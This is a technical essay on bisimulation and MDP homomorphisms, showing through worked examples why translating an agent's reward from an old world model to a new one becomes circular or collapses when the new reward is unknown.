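# Bisimulation without a known reward, and the circularity in translating values between world models

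## What is bisimulation, and why would an agent that changes its world model want it?

Bisimulation relates states of a system that behave the same way. Two states are bisimilar when each can match any step possible from the other, and the states they lead to can match each other in the same way, without end. Computer scientists developed the idea around 1980 to compare processes. Researchers in planning and reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards) later applied it to decision problems, mainly to shrink a large model to a small one on which the best plan is easier to compute.

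Bisimulation may also help an agent keep its goal when it changes its world model. Suppose the goal refers to states of the current model, and the agent then replaces that model with a better one. The goal now refers to states that the new model doesn't contain. If some states of the new model behave just as certain old states did, it may seem reasonable to give them the same value.

### A decision problem and its quotient

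The standard model of a decision problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal value V(s) is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy can achieve starting from s.

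In a simple example, an agent controls the heater in a room with a loose blind. The room is cold or warm and the blind is up or down, which makes four states. The agent can heat or wait. Heating turns a cold room warm with probability 0.9 and always keeps a warm room warm. Waiting always leaves a cold room cold, and a warm room goes cold with probability 0.5. A draught moves the blind regardless of what the agent does. A raised blind stays up with probability 0.8, and a lowered one stays down with probability 0.6. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step that begins in a warm room and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

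The agent's reward doesn't depend on the blind, so we would like to leave the blind out of the model. Merging the two cold states into one block and the two warm states into another gives a quotient, the smaller model whose states are the blocks of an equivalence relation. The merger is valid only if, for each action, all states in a block have the same reward and the same probability of moving into each block. Heating a cold room with the blind up leads to "warm, up" with probability 0.72 and to "warm, down" with probability 0.18. With the blind down, the probabilities are 0.36 and 0.54. Both pairs add up to 0.9, and the quotient uses only this total. In the two-state model, the best policy is always to heat, and the value of a warm room is 10 and that of a cold room about 8.9.

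Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) gave the standard definition of this kind of merger for MDPs in *Equivalence Notions and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004) restate it in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*. In their version, an equivalence relation on the states is a bisimulation if, for every action a, any two related states s and t satisfy two conditions.

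Reward condition: R(s, a) = R(t, a).

Transition condition: P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) for every block C of related states.

Here P(C | s, a) is the total probability of landing somewhere in C. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them.

The transition condition refers to the blocks of the relation it helps define. This is harmless because the definition is a test for a relation one already has. The relation that keeps every state separate always passes but merges no states, so one takes the largest relation that passes. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) places bisimulation between two extremes, one that separates every state and one that groups them all together. To find the largest bisimulation, one starts with all states in a single block. In the procedure Ferns and colleagues describe, an algorithm splits the states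 by reward, then splits any block whose members differ in their probability of reaching some other block, and repeats this second step until no block needs splitting. In the heated room, the first pass separates warm from cold and later passes change nothing.

The transition and reward conditions have separate histories. Park and Milner worked with systems that had neither probabilities nor rewards, and Larsen and Skou added probabilities in 1991. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, used only the transition condition. They called a partition of an MDP's states homogeneous if, for each action, states in the same block have the same probability of moving to each other block. Their algorithm refines any starting partition until it is homogeneous, so to account for rewards, it has to start from a partition that already separates states by reward. The 2003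 definition included the reward in the relation itself. Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, call this "a minor modification". It is minor mathematically, but the reward condition is the hard part for an agent that has lost its reward function.

### Two models, and maps between them

To compare two models that share their actions, one can combine them into one large MDP, with no transitions between the two models' states, and apply the same definition. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, trace the use of this construction for transferring policies between tasks to earlier work by Phillips. Call the models M0 and M1, with rewards R0 and R1 and transition probabilities P0 and P1. A state s of M0 and a state t of M1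 are bisimilar if, for every action a and every block C (which may now have members in both models), R0(s, a) = R1(t, a) and P0(C | s, a) = P1(C | t, a). The four-state room and its two-state quotient are related in this way. The reward condition now involves two reward functions.

A homomorphism expresses the correspondence as a map. Ravindran and Barto adapted the notion from the theory of finite automata to MDPs in 2001, and *Approximate Homomorphisms* (Ravindran and Barto, 2004) gives the full definition. A homomorphism from M to a usually smaller model M′ consists of a map f from the states of M onto those of M′ and, for each state s, a map gₛ from the actions available in s onto those available in f(s). These maps must again satisfy two conditions.

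Reward condition: R′(f(s), gₛ(a)) = R(s, a).

The transition condition is that P′(f(s′) | f(s), gₛ(a)) equals the total probability, under P, that taking action a in state s leads to a state that f maps to f(s′).

If every gₛ leaves the actions unchanged, the transition condition is the same as in bisimulation. The action maps matter when a problem has a symmetry that exchanges actions. Ravindran and Barto use a square grid, symmetric about a diagonal, with four moves and a goal in one corner. Going east from cell A and going north from its mirror image B each bring the agent one step closer to the goal. Bisimulation compares east in A with east in B, so it keeps the cells apart. A homomorphism can merge them by sending "east in A" and "north in B" to the same action of the smaller model, and this grid cannot be reduced at all without such state-dependent action maps.

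When f and all the action maps are one-to-one, the homomorphism is an isomorphism. An isomorphism from a model to itself is called an automorphism, or symmetry. Ravindran and Barto (2003) point out in *SMDP Homomorphisms* that the grid has two symmetries. One leaves everything in place, and the other reflects the grid about the diagonal, swapping north with east and south with west.

Bisimulation can also be loosened to fit such cases. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008), in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, define a "lax" bisimulation in which each action in one state must have a matching action in the other, with the same reward and the same transition probabilities to blocks, but possibly a different name. They prove that two states are related this way exactly when some homomorphism sends them to the same state. So if actions may change names, choosing between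 the relation and the map is mostly a matter of convenience.

### What the reward condition buys

Bisimilar states have the same optimal value. The proof goes by induction on the number of steps the agent has left. Let Vₙ(s) be the most that the agent can expect to collect from s in n steps. Then V₀(s) = 0, and

Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. Suppose that any two related states agree on Vₙ, as they trivially do for n = 0. Then Vₙ takes one value on each block, and the sum depends only on the probabilities of reaching the various blocks. By the transition condition, those probabilities are the same from s and from t. By the reward condition, so is R. The bracket therefore comes out equal for every action, its maximum is equal too, and s and t agree on Vₙ₊₁. As n grows, Vₙ converges to the optimal value, and the agreement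 survives in the limit.

Each step of the induction uses both conditions. Panangaden and colleagues prove the corresponding result for homomorphisms by starting from the immediate reward instead of zero, so the reward condition is their base case and the induction cannot start without it.

A two-state example shows why the transition condition is not enough on its own. Suppose there is only one action, which leads from s back to s with reward 1 and from t back to t with reward 0. If we put both states in one block, the transition condition holds, because each state reaches that block with probability 1. But with γ = 0.9, s has value 10 and t has value 0. The merged state would need a single reward, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

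The reward at one state can also determine whether two other states with the same immediate reward are bisimilar. Ferns and colleagues give an example with four states, s, t, u and v, and one action. State s leads to v with probability p, t leads to v with probability q, and u never leads to v. Only v can have a nonzero reward. If its reward is zero, all four states are bisimilar. If it is positive, v is not bisimilar to any other state, and s and t are bisimilar only if p equals q.

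An optimal policy for the smaller model also yields an optimal policy for the larger one. Ravindran and Barto "lift" the policy by having the agent, in each state s, take an action that gₛ maps to the one the policy prescribes in f(s). They also bound the loss when the conditions hold only approximately, with separate terms for errors in the rewards and in the transitions. Even if the transitions are exactly right, when the rewards are off by at most K the bound is 2K/(1 − γ), or 20K at a discount factor of 0.9.

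### Degrees of likeness

Exact equality of probabilities is a brittle requirement. In the four-state example, if p and q differ in the fifth decimal place, s and t are not bisimilar, though for any practical purpose they are the same. Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance, the bisimulation metric. In a common form it reads

d(s, t) = maxₐ { |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · W( P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a); d ) }.

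The first term is the difference in reward. The second is W, the Kantorovich or Wasserstein distance between the two distributions over next states. If each distribution is pictured as heaps of earth on the states, W is the least work needed to rearrange the first set of heaps into the second, when moving a unit of earth from x to y takes d(x, y) work. The distance d therefore appears on both sides of the formula. Starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly converges to a unique solution. This solution is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar, and it is never smaller than the difference between their optimal values.

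In the heated room, two cold states that differ only in the blind are at distance 0. A cold and a warm state are at distance 1.82, while their optimal values differ by only 1.10. The distance is larger because the formula takes the worst case over all actions, and here the worst case is waiting, which no sensible policy would choose. In *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, Castro and Precup (2010) used such distances to decide which actions to carry over from a small task to a large one. They found the metric inherently pessimistic and proposed variants that transferred actions better.

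For two models, Tao and colleagues put R0(s, a) and R1(t, a) into the reward term and compare next-state distributions across the models. The resulting metric also bounds the difference between the optimal value of s in M0 and that of t in M1. In a follow-up, *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), they extend the metric to models with different actions and apply it to an agent that moves from one model to another. Suppose the agent keeps an optimal policy for the old model and applies it in the new one using a map f from new states to old ones. If the agent matches actions as well as the metric allows, its loss in the new model is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between a new state and its image under f.

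### The agent that changes its model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that might want such a map. Programmers write its goal by hand, as a function on the states of a model they understand, which de Blanc calls an ontology. An agent that can only ever use one model is not very powerful, so the programmers will want it to be able to improve or replace the model. Suppose the agent has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The motion of atoms determines the temperature, so the goal is a function of that motion. Now the agent switches to quantum physics, where atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all. The agent still has its old reward R0, but R0 takes a state of the old model M0 as its argument, and the new model M1 does not have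 those states. This is an ontological crisis, and the agent cannot plan until it settles what its goal amounts to in the new model.

The agent lacks a map f from the states of M1 to those of M0. With f, it could give each new state the reward of the corresponding old state, R1 = R0∘f, which is called the pullback of R0. It might find f by matching how states behave, but not by matching their names or components, because the quantum model has no entry for "atom". In the new model, as in the old, some states follow when the heater has been on for an hour, and others follow when someone opens a window in January. These plausibly correspond to "warm" and "cold", whatever they consist of. De Blanc therefore wants the map to depend on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states.

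Machine learning experiments give this some support. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) trained controllers on camera images so that the distance between two images' learned codes matched the bisimulation distance between the images. In a simulated driving task, the resulting codes left out clouds, weather and time of day. Two images can differ in every pixel and still be bisimilar, because the metric does not depend on what a state is made of. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) applies the metric to agents built on language models for much the same reason, because states that are close under it lead to similar rewards and similar futures, however different they look. In the driving task, though, the controller received its reward throughout training, and that reward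 determined that the clouds were irrelevant.

There is also reason to expect the old and new models to be alike. De Blanc argues that because both describe the same world, each should resemble it, and so they should resemble each other. The resemblance will rarely be exact, since a new model that made the same predictions as the old one would be no improvement. The agent therefore needs a measure of how similar the models are more than a test of whether they are equivalent, and de Blanc proposes searching for the probabilistic map between them that comes closest to an isomorphism.

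Bisimulation seems to offer all of this, along with a theorem that matched states have equal value, which is the assurance an agent would want before moving a goal from one model to another. But the theorem requires matched states to have equal rewards. Checking this between an old model and a new one means comparing R0 with R1, and R1 is the function the agent set out to find.

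## Why does the definition become circular when the new reward is unknown?

The agent knows the old model M0 in full. It knows only the states, transition probabilities and actions of the new model M1, and the actions are the same as in M0. It doesn't know the reward R1 or how the new states correspond to the old ones, and it planned to use that correspondence to work out R1.

The transition condition compares P0 with P1 and raises no difficulty. The reward condition requires R0(s, a) = R1(t, a), but the agent doesn't know R1 until it has copied the old rewards across. To copy them, it must already know which states correspond, which is what the definition is meant to determine.

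The standard algorithm gets stuck in its first pass, which splits the states by reward, because the new states' rewards are unknown. If the agent treats "unknown" as a separate value, every new state ends up in a different block from every old state. Later passes only split blocks further, so no new state ever corresponds to an old one. If the agent instead lets "unknown" match any value, a new state matches both an old state with reward 1 and an old state with reward 0. Those two old states don't match each other, so the three can't form a block.

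Shrinking each model separately doesn't avoid the circularity either. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) calls two MDPs bisimilar if each has a bisimulation quotient and the two quotients are isomorphic. But a bisimulation quotient of M1 merges only states with equal rewards, so the agent would need R1 before it could compare the models.

### A circle that does no harm

The transition condition is also circular, and the usual solution is to take the largest relation that satisfies it. Sangiorgi (2012) explains in *An Introduction to Bisimulation and Coinduction* that a largest one exists because the union of all bisimulations is itself a bisimulation. The definition has to specify the largest relation because, as *A Formalization of the Process Algebra CCS in HOL4* (2017) points out, the recursive clause alone doesn't determine a relation, and even the empty relation satisfies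 it.

When R1 is unknown, a solution consists of a correspondence and a reward, and such solutions can't in general be combined. One correspondence might match a new state t to an old state worth 1, and another might match t to an old state worth 0. Each is consistent with its own R1, but their union would require R1(t) to be both 1 and 0. We therefore can't resolve the circularity in the usual way, by choosing the largest solution, because in general there isn't one.

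### What the reward condition still does

Suppose the agent has a map f from new states to old ones that preserves transitions, meaning that it meets the transition condition for a homomorphism with the actions unchanged. The agent doesn't know the new reward R1, so it defines R1(t, a) = R0(f(t), a). The reward condition for f is the same equation, so every transition-preserving map satisfies it when R1 is defined from that map. If the agent had already known both rewards, the condition could have rejected some of these maps.

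This weakens the theorem that made bisimulation attractive. Zhang (2026), in *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning*, proves a version for maps that satisfy the two conditions only approximately. If the agent lifts a policy from the smaller model to the larger one, the policy's values in the two models differ by at most

(ε_r + γ · V_max · ε_P) / (1 − γ),

where ε_r is the largest mismatch in rewards, ε_P the largest mismatch in transitions, and V_max the largest value the rewards allow. With R1 = R0∘f, ε_r is zero for every f. If f also preserves transitions exactly, the whole bound is zero, and the agent will value each plan in M1 exactly as it would have valued the corresponding plan in M0. But this holds for a perverse f as much as for a sensible one. The theorem shows that the agent applies its translation consistently, and it gives no evidence that the translation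 is right.

The reward condition can still fail when a relation matches one new state to several old ones. R1(t, a) must equal R0(s, a) for every old state s that corresponds to t, so those old states must all have the same reward for action a. This is the only restriction the condition imposes, and the agent can check it without knowing R1 by comparing values of R0.

### One solution, or many

A circular definition can still have solutions. Each transition-preserving map yields exactly one R1, so the agent has as many solutions as there are such maps, and that number depends on the two models.

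In the heated room, suppose the old model has two states, cold and warm, and the new model adds the blind. Only one map preserves transitions, the one that sends each of the four new states to its temperature. To see why, suppose a map sent a cold state to "warm". In the old model, heating a warm room always keeps it warm. In the new model, heating a cold room can lead to any of the four states, so the map would have to send all four to "warm". Waiting could then never lead to "cold", as it should half the time. A map can't send a warm state to "cold" either. Heating that state would have to lead to "warm" with probability 0.9, as heating a cold room does in the old model, but the new model's probabilities for the blind (0.8 and 0.2, or 0.4 and 0.6) don't add up to 0.9 in any combination. So R1 is 1 in the two warm states and 0 in the others, and the agent never has to guess.

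The earlier example with a single action has many solutions. Its old states s and t each lead only to themselves, with rewards 1 and 0. Let the new model have two states, x and y, that also lead only to themselves. All four maps from {x, y} to {s, t} preserve transitions, and together they produce every possible assignment of 0s and 1s to x and y. If f must reach both old states, two maps remain. One assigns reward 1 to x and the other assigns it to y, and the dynamics give no reason to prefer either map.

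### No solution: corridors of four and five squares

De Blanc's example has no exact solution. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and moving into an end wall leaves it in place. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc also gives the agent sensors that detect the ends. Without them, the agent can rely only on the effects of its two moves.

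We number the squares from the left and write (i, j) when old square i corresponds to new square j. Because each move has a single outcome, the transition condition requires only that if (i, j) is in the relation, so are the pair reached by moving left in both corridors and the pair reached by moving right in both.

Start from any pair at all. Four moves to the left lead to (1, 1). From there, moves to the right lead to (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), and one more leads to (4, 5), because the old corridor has run out and the new one hasn't. Moves to the left from (4, 5) lead to (3, 4), (2, 3) and (1, 2), and then back to (1, 1). Every nonempty dynamics-only bisimulation therefore contains these eight pairs:

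| New square | Corresponding old squares |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 |
| 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 5 | 4 |

No move leads out of this set, so the eight pairs form a dynamics-only bisimulation, and it is the smallest nonempty one. Any larger one adds pairs to these eight, which puts more constraints on the reward.

The reward condition requires corresponding squares to have the same reward. New square 4 corresponds to old squares 3 and 4, so R0(3) = R1(4) = R0(4). Similarly, new square 3 requires R0(2) = R0(3), and new square 2 requires R0(1) = R0(2), so all four old squares must have the same reward. (A reward attached to moves could still distinguish left from right, but not one square from another.) Only a constant reward can be translated exactly, and it gives the agent no reason to prefer any square. De Blanc's goal, which assigns 1 to the right end and 0 elsewhere, therefore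 cannot be translated exactly. There is no transition-preserving map either, because a map would pair new square 4 with only one old square, while the moves require two.

The length of the corridor makes no difference. If an agent believes the corridor has 1,000 squares and finds that it has 1,001, the same moves match each new square, except the two at the ends, to two neighbouring old squares, and again only a constant remains. This is the same brittleness of exact matching that *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) gives as the reason for working with approximate homomorphisms.

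The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives two tests for a definition that introduces a new term. The definition should settle how to use the term, and it should not let anyone establish essentially new claims. Suppose we define R1 by saying that each new state has the reward of every old state it corresponds to. With the two looping states, this definition fails the first test because it doesn't settle whether x or y has the reward. In the corridor, it fails the second because it implies that old squares 3 and 4 are worth the same, which is a false claim about the old model alone.

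### Coarse models and wrong models

If f maps each new state to its description in the old model's terms, the transition condition requires the old model to have given the right probability to every change of description. A merely coarse model can meet this condition, as the two-state model of the heated room does. It leaves out the blind, but everything it predicts about the temperature is correct. A wrong model fails because it makes at least one false prediction in its own terms. The four-square model of the corridor, for example, predicts that three moves to the left take the agent from the right end to the left end, when it actually takes four.

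Some other map may still preserve transitions by accident. For instance, if the old model has a state that no action leaves, mapping every new state to it preserves transitions but gives all the new states the same reward. So an agent whose old model was wrong has to settle for an approximate correspondence to keep its goal.

That is the usual situation in an ontological crisis. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, warns that models at different levels may seriously contradict each other. An approach without bisimulation can also fail to find a match. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the agent searches its learned model for a variable that fits a specification written in advance, such as "John Smith" in a goal about John Smith's health, but the model may contain no such variable.

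If the map only has to be approximately right, there is again more than one candidate. Of the 1,024 maps from the five new squares to the four old ones, none gets all ten moves right (two for each new square), and exactly two get nine. The first sends new squares 1 to 5 to old squares 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, and is wrong only for a move left from square 5. The second sends them to 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and is wrong only for a move right from square 1. The agent earns its reward on squares 4 and 5 under the first map, but only on square 5 under the second. De Blanc finds the right end the most plausible place for the agent to stand, and stopping one square short of it only marginally plausible. The reward condition doesn't rule out either map, because R1 = R0∘f satisfies it for both.

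The error bound can also be too loose to be useful. Zhang measures transition mismatch on a scale from 0 to 2 and takes the worst case over all states and actions, so a single state-action pair with completely mismatched transitions sets ε_P to 2. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is then 180, even though no two values can differ by more than 10.

### The metric has the same problem

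The bisimulation metric tolerates inexact matches, but it still depends on the new model's reward. Between two models, its reward term is |R0(s, a) − R1(t, a)|, so without R1 the agent has a different metric for every reward it might try. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) shows that a bisimulation distance is also the optimal value of an auxiliary decision problem. In that problem, one player chooses actions to expose differences between two states, and an opponent pairs up the outcomes to hide them. The reward is the difference between the two states' rewards, up to a constant factor. So to compute the distance, an agent that can't plan because it lacks a reward would have to solve another planning problem whose reward depends on the missing one.

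Tao and colleagues get their tightest guarantee for policy transfer when f maps each new state to the nearest old state under the metric. This is sensible for an agent that has both rewards. An agent without R1 could try to do the same by guessing R1, computing the distances, deriving f from them, and checking whether R0∘f matches the guess.

The corridor shows that this check can confirm a wrong guess. Suppose the old reward is at the right end, on square 4, and the agent wrongly guesses that the new reward is at the left end, on square 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the largest possible distance is 10, which applies when some sequence of moves keeps two squares' rewards different forever. New square 1 is at distance 10 from old squares 1, 2 and 3, because the rewards always differ if the agent keeps moving left. It is only 9 from old square 4, because those two rewards agree at the start.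 The nearest old square is therefore 4, which has reward 1, as guessed. New squares 2 to 5 are at distance 10 from old square 4, because the rewards always differ if the agent keeps moving right. They are at most 9 from the other old squares, so the nearest old square has reward 0, again as guessed.

A guess that puts the reward on the right end also confirms itself, as do the guesses that reward every new square or none. The distances differ between these guesses, though. The largest distance from a new square to its nearest old square is about 3.8 when the reward is on the right end, 7.3 when no square has a reward, and 9 for the other two guesses. An agent could rank candidate rewards by this distance, and here the sensible guess would come first. But the agent would then be searching for the reward that best fits the two models' dynamics, and whether that is the reward it ought to have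 depends on how much the dynamics can reveal about its goal.

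## What is left if the reward is simply dropped?

The agent can compare the transition probabilities of its two models without knowing R1, so it could try to avoid the circularity by dropping the reward condition and keeping the transition condition. The resulting dynamics-only bisimulation always has a largest solution, but that solution matches every state with every other.

### One block is always enough

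Suppose every action is available in every state, and let C be a single block containing all the states of both models. The transition condition requires P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) for any two states s and t and any action a. Both sides equal 1 whatever the transition probabilities are, because every action leads to a state in C. Relating every pair of states is therefore a dynamics-only bisimulation, and it is the largest because no pairs are left to add. Its quotient collapses both models into one state, which no action ever leaves.

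The standard algorithm starts with all states in one block and splits them first by reward, then by their probabilities of moving to each block. Without rewards, the first split never happens. Every state then moves to the same block, so the algorithm stops with all states still in that block.

This is consistent with the heated room, where the dynamics left only one possible map, because a map must pick exactly one old state for each new state, and the old model keeps cold and warm apart. A relation may match a new state to both, and the largest relation does. Each new state would then have to take on the rewards of all the old states, which is possible only if the old reward is the same in every state. The corridor led to the same result because four squares don't fit five, but here it happens with any two models, even identical copies.

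Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, describe the collapse for an agent that hasn't found any reward yet. Their agent walks through a park beside a pond with a camera. Its position on the path matters to its task, but the ducks on the pond don't, so bisimulation should merge images that differ only in the ducks. Their Claim 2 applies the two conditions only to states that have positive probability under some distribution d, since the agent has no information about the rest. If the reward is zero for every action in all of those states, then merging all states into one is a valid bisimulation in this restricted sense. The transition condition holds for the reason just given, and the reward condition holds because every reward is zero. So until the agent finds a reward, bisimulation may merge images from different positions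 on the path too, and the merged model doesn't help the agent decide where to explore.

That agent lacks data, and a later reward may split the states again. For an agent whose reward is zero everywhere, the collapse is correct, because all states are worth the same. An agent in an ontological crisis, by contrast, has a goal and lacks only the form that goal takes in the new model. If it drops the reward from the comparison, it treats an unknown reward as zero and gives up the goal it was trying to keep.

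### Distances shrink to zero

Using a distance instead of a yes-or-no relation doesn't help. If all rewards are zero, the formula for the bisimulation metric becomes

d(s, t) = γ · maxₐ W( P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a); d ).

Setting every distance to zero satisfies this, because all the earth then moves a distance of zero. To show that this is the only solution, let D be the largest distance between any two states. Each distribution holds one unit of earth, and none of it moves farther than D, so the right-hand side is at most γD. Hence D ≤ γD, and since γ is less than 1, D must be 0.

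With rewards put back, the same argument limits the distances by the differences in reward. If the rewards of two states for the same action never differ by more than Δ, then D ≤ Δ + γD, so D ≤ Δ/(1 − γ). At a discount factor of 0.9, no distance can exceed ten times the largest difference in reward. The transitions determine how reward differences in one part of the model affect distances in another, but they create no distance on their own.

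The uniqueness of the zero solution depends on discounting. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, study the case γ = 1, in which the formula may have infinitely many solutions. For example, if two states each lead only to themselves, the formula without rewards reads d(s, t) = d(s, t), which any number satisfies. The paper therefore defines the metric as the value of a game like the one Pérez describes, in which one player collects the reward differences that the other tries to hide. It also proves that this value is the smallest solution of the formula. If all reward differences are zero, the first player has nothing to collect, so the distances are again zero.

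### The empty model

The AI safety researcher Erik Jenner reaches the same point by asking what a good model should contain. In his essay *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, a robot has to catch a ball. The robot needn't track every pixel from its camera, but what it does track should be enough to predict what it will be tracking a moment later. Letting the world run and then summarising it should give the same result as summarising it first and then running the model. The ball's position and velocity in three dimensions are enough if one ignores the air. Whether the robot has caught the ball is not enough, because knowing that it hasn't caught the ball yet is a poor guide to whether it soon will.

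A model with no variables passes the test because, in Jenner's words, it "makes perfect predictions about everything it tracks". This empty model is the same as the one-state quotient. Its only drawback, on this test, is that the robot can't use it to tell whether it has succeeded. A complete model of the world also perfectly predicts everything it tracks, so the test can't determine how much detail to keep.

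### Why computer science avoids the collapse

Computer scientists used bisimulation for years without rewards, and it didn't make all states equivalent. They worked with labelled transition systems, in which each step has a label and some steps are possible only in some states. For example, a vending machine can deliver tea when it holds a coin but not when it is waiting for one. Bisimilar states must match each other's steps label for label, so these two states aren't bisimilar, and the relation that pairs every state with every other isn't a bisimulation. But this depends on the modeller's choice of labels. If she had labelled every step "something happens", and the machine never stopped, all its states would be bisimilar.

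When every action in an MDP is available in every state, the names of the available actions don't distinguish any states, so the reward is the only label that can.

Jenner's follow-up essay, *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras*, presents the general form of this idea, which comes from category theory. One first chooses a rule F that turns a set of states S into a set F(S) of possible descriptions of what can happen at a state. A system, or coalgebra, is a function α that gives each state in S its description in F(S). Suppose a second system has states T and descriptions β. A map f from S to T is a valid abstraction if

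β(f(s)) = F(f)(α(s)) for every state s,

where F(f) rewrites a description by replacing each state in it with its image under f. For MDPs this is the transition condition, together with whatever else F includes.

The collapse is the map that sends all of S to a single state. Whether it is valid depends on F:

| What F describes at each state | When all states can merge |
|---|---|
| For each action, the set of possible next states | When the same actions are possible everywhere |
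| For each action, the probabilities of the next states | Always |
| A label from a fixed set | When all states have the same label |
| For each action, a reward and the probabilities of the next states | When each action has the same reward everywhere |

The second row is an MDP without its reward. A set with one element has only one probability distribution, so there is only one single-state system of this kind, and every system maps onto it. The first row has several single-state systems, because the state may or may not allow each action. Jenner says the version with actions and probabilities is not a complete account of a good abstraction, because it ignores goals.

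*Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras* (2025) likewise treats bisimulation of MDPs as a special case of this general notion. In a framework from *Universal Decision Learners* (2026), the modeller explicitly declares which features of a system count, and the theory merges the states that agree on all of them. This yields the usual bisimulation quotient only if the declared features include enough information about rewards and transitions. If the modeller declares only the optimal value, states with equal values merge even when their rewards or transitions differ. So the general theory explains how to preserve a chosen distinction, but it doesn't determine which distinction to choose.

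### Two lamps and five models

The collapse is the largest dynamics-only bisimulation, but there are smaller ones. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) notes that the transition condition has a forerunner in lumpability, a term Kemeny and Snell used in 1960. A grouping of the states of a Markov chain (a process without actions or rewards) is lumpable if the groups also form a Markov chain. Many groupings may pass this test, and we might hope that one of them stands out even without a reward.

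Consider two lamps, A and B, each with its own toggle. There are four states, since each lamp is on or off, and two actions, toggling A and toggling B. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways. A grouping predicts itself if the current group and the action always determine the next group. Exactly five groupings do this, and each is the coarsest adequate model for some reward:

| What the grouping tracks | Groups | A reward that calls for it |
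|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4 | 1 when both lamps are on |
| Lamp A | 2 | 1 when lamp A is on |
| Lamp B | 2 | 1 when lamp B is on |
| Whether the lamps agree | 2 | 1 when the lamps agree |
| Nothing | 1 | The same in every state |

There are no other self-predicting groupings. Two states can differ in lamp A alone, in lamp B alone, or in both. Suppose a grouping merges the two states with B off, which differ in A alone. Toggling B leads from these to the two states with B on, so the grouping must merge those as well. Likewise, for each of the other kinds of difference, a grouping that merges one pair must merge the other pair of that kind. A self-predicting grouping is therefore determined by the kinds of difference it ignores. Ignoring none gives the first row, and ignoring exactly one gives the next three. A grouping that ignores two kinds must also ignore the third, because any change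 of the third kind combines one change of each of the other two, so all four states merge.

In the first row, an agent that values having both lamps on has to track each one, because knowing only whether both are on now isn't always enough to predict whether both will be on next. If they aren't both on, toggling A leaves both on when only A was off, but not when both were off.

The dynamics give no reason to prefer one of the five. Preferring small models leads to the one that tracks nothing, and preferring detail leads to the one that tracks everything. The three in between have two states each, and none is a coarser version of another. On a staircase with a switch at each end, the light depends on whether the two switches agree, so tracking whether the lamps agree is less artificial than it may seem. Someone who knows only how the switches move can't tell whether they control two separate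 lamps or one staircase light.

The same reasoning gives 16 self-predicting groupings for three lamps and almost 230 million for ten. A similar choice arises in *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, where Jenner considers an urn from which someone draws red, green and blue balls without putting them back. If the number of draws so far is known, one can track the blue balls drawn, the total of blue and red, or each colour separately, and each of these models predicts its own future values as accurately as the full state of the urn would. Tracking the product of blue and red fails this test, because a product of four may mean four blue and one red or two of each, and the odds for the next draw differ. Self-prediction therefore excludes some models, and Jenner orders the rest by whether one can be computed from another. He leaves open when there is a single smallest model that contains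 what the agent needs.

With a reward, the agent doesn't face this choice, because the standard algorithm leads to exactly one row of the table. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (2025) notes that one MDP may have many bisimulations, and likewise takes the largest, after replacing the reward with another function.

### Collapse in neural networks

Engineers who train networks to compress observations have run into the same problem. The driving controller that learned to ignore clouds used Deep Bisimulation for Control, or DBC. Its encoder, the network that turns images into codes, learns to reproduce a distance. To save computation, that distance compares only what happens under the agent's current policy and leaves out the maximum over all actions.

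Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, showed that learning a bisimulation metric from rewards is vulnerable when rewards are sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. Early in training, the agent may see no differences in reward, so the distances its encoder should reproduce are all zero, even if the environment contains a reward that the agent hasn't found yet. For deterministic transitions, they proved that the average distance between states is the average difference in reward multiplied by a constant, which is 1/(1 − γ) in the usual form of the metric. When they tested this on balancing a pole on a cart, the ratio of average distance to average reward difference settled at the predicted value.

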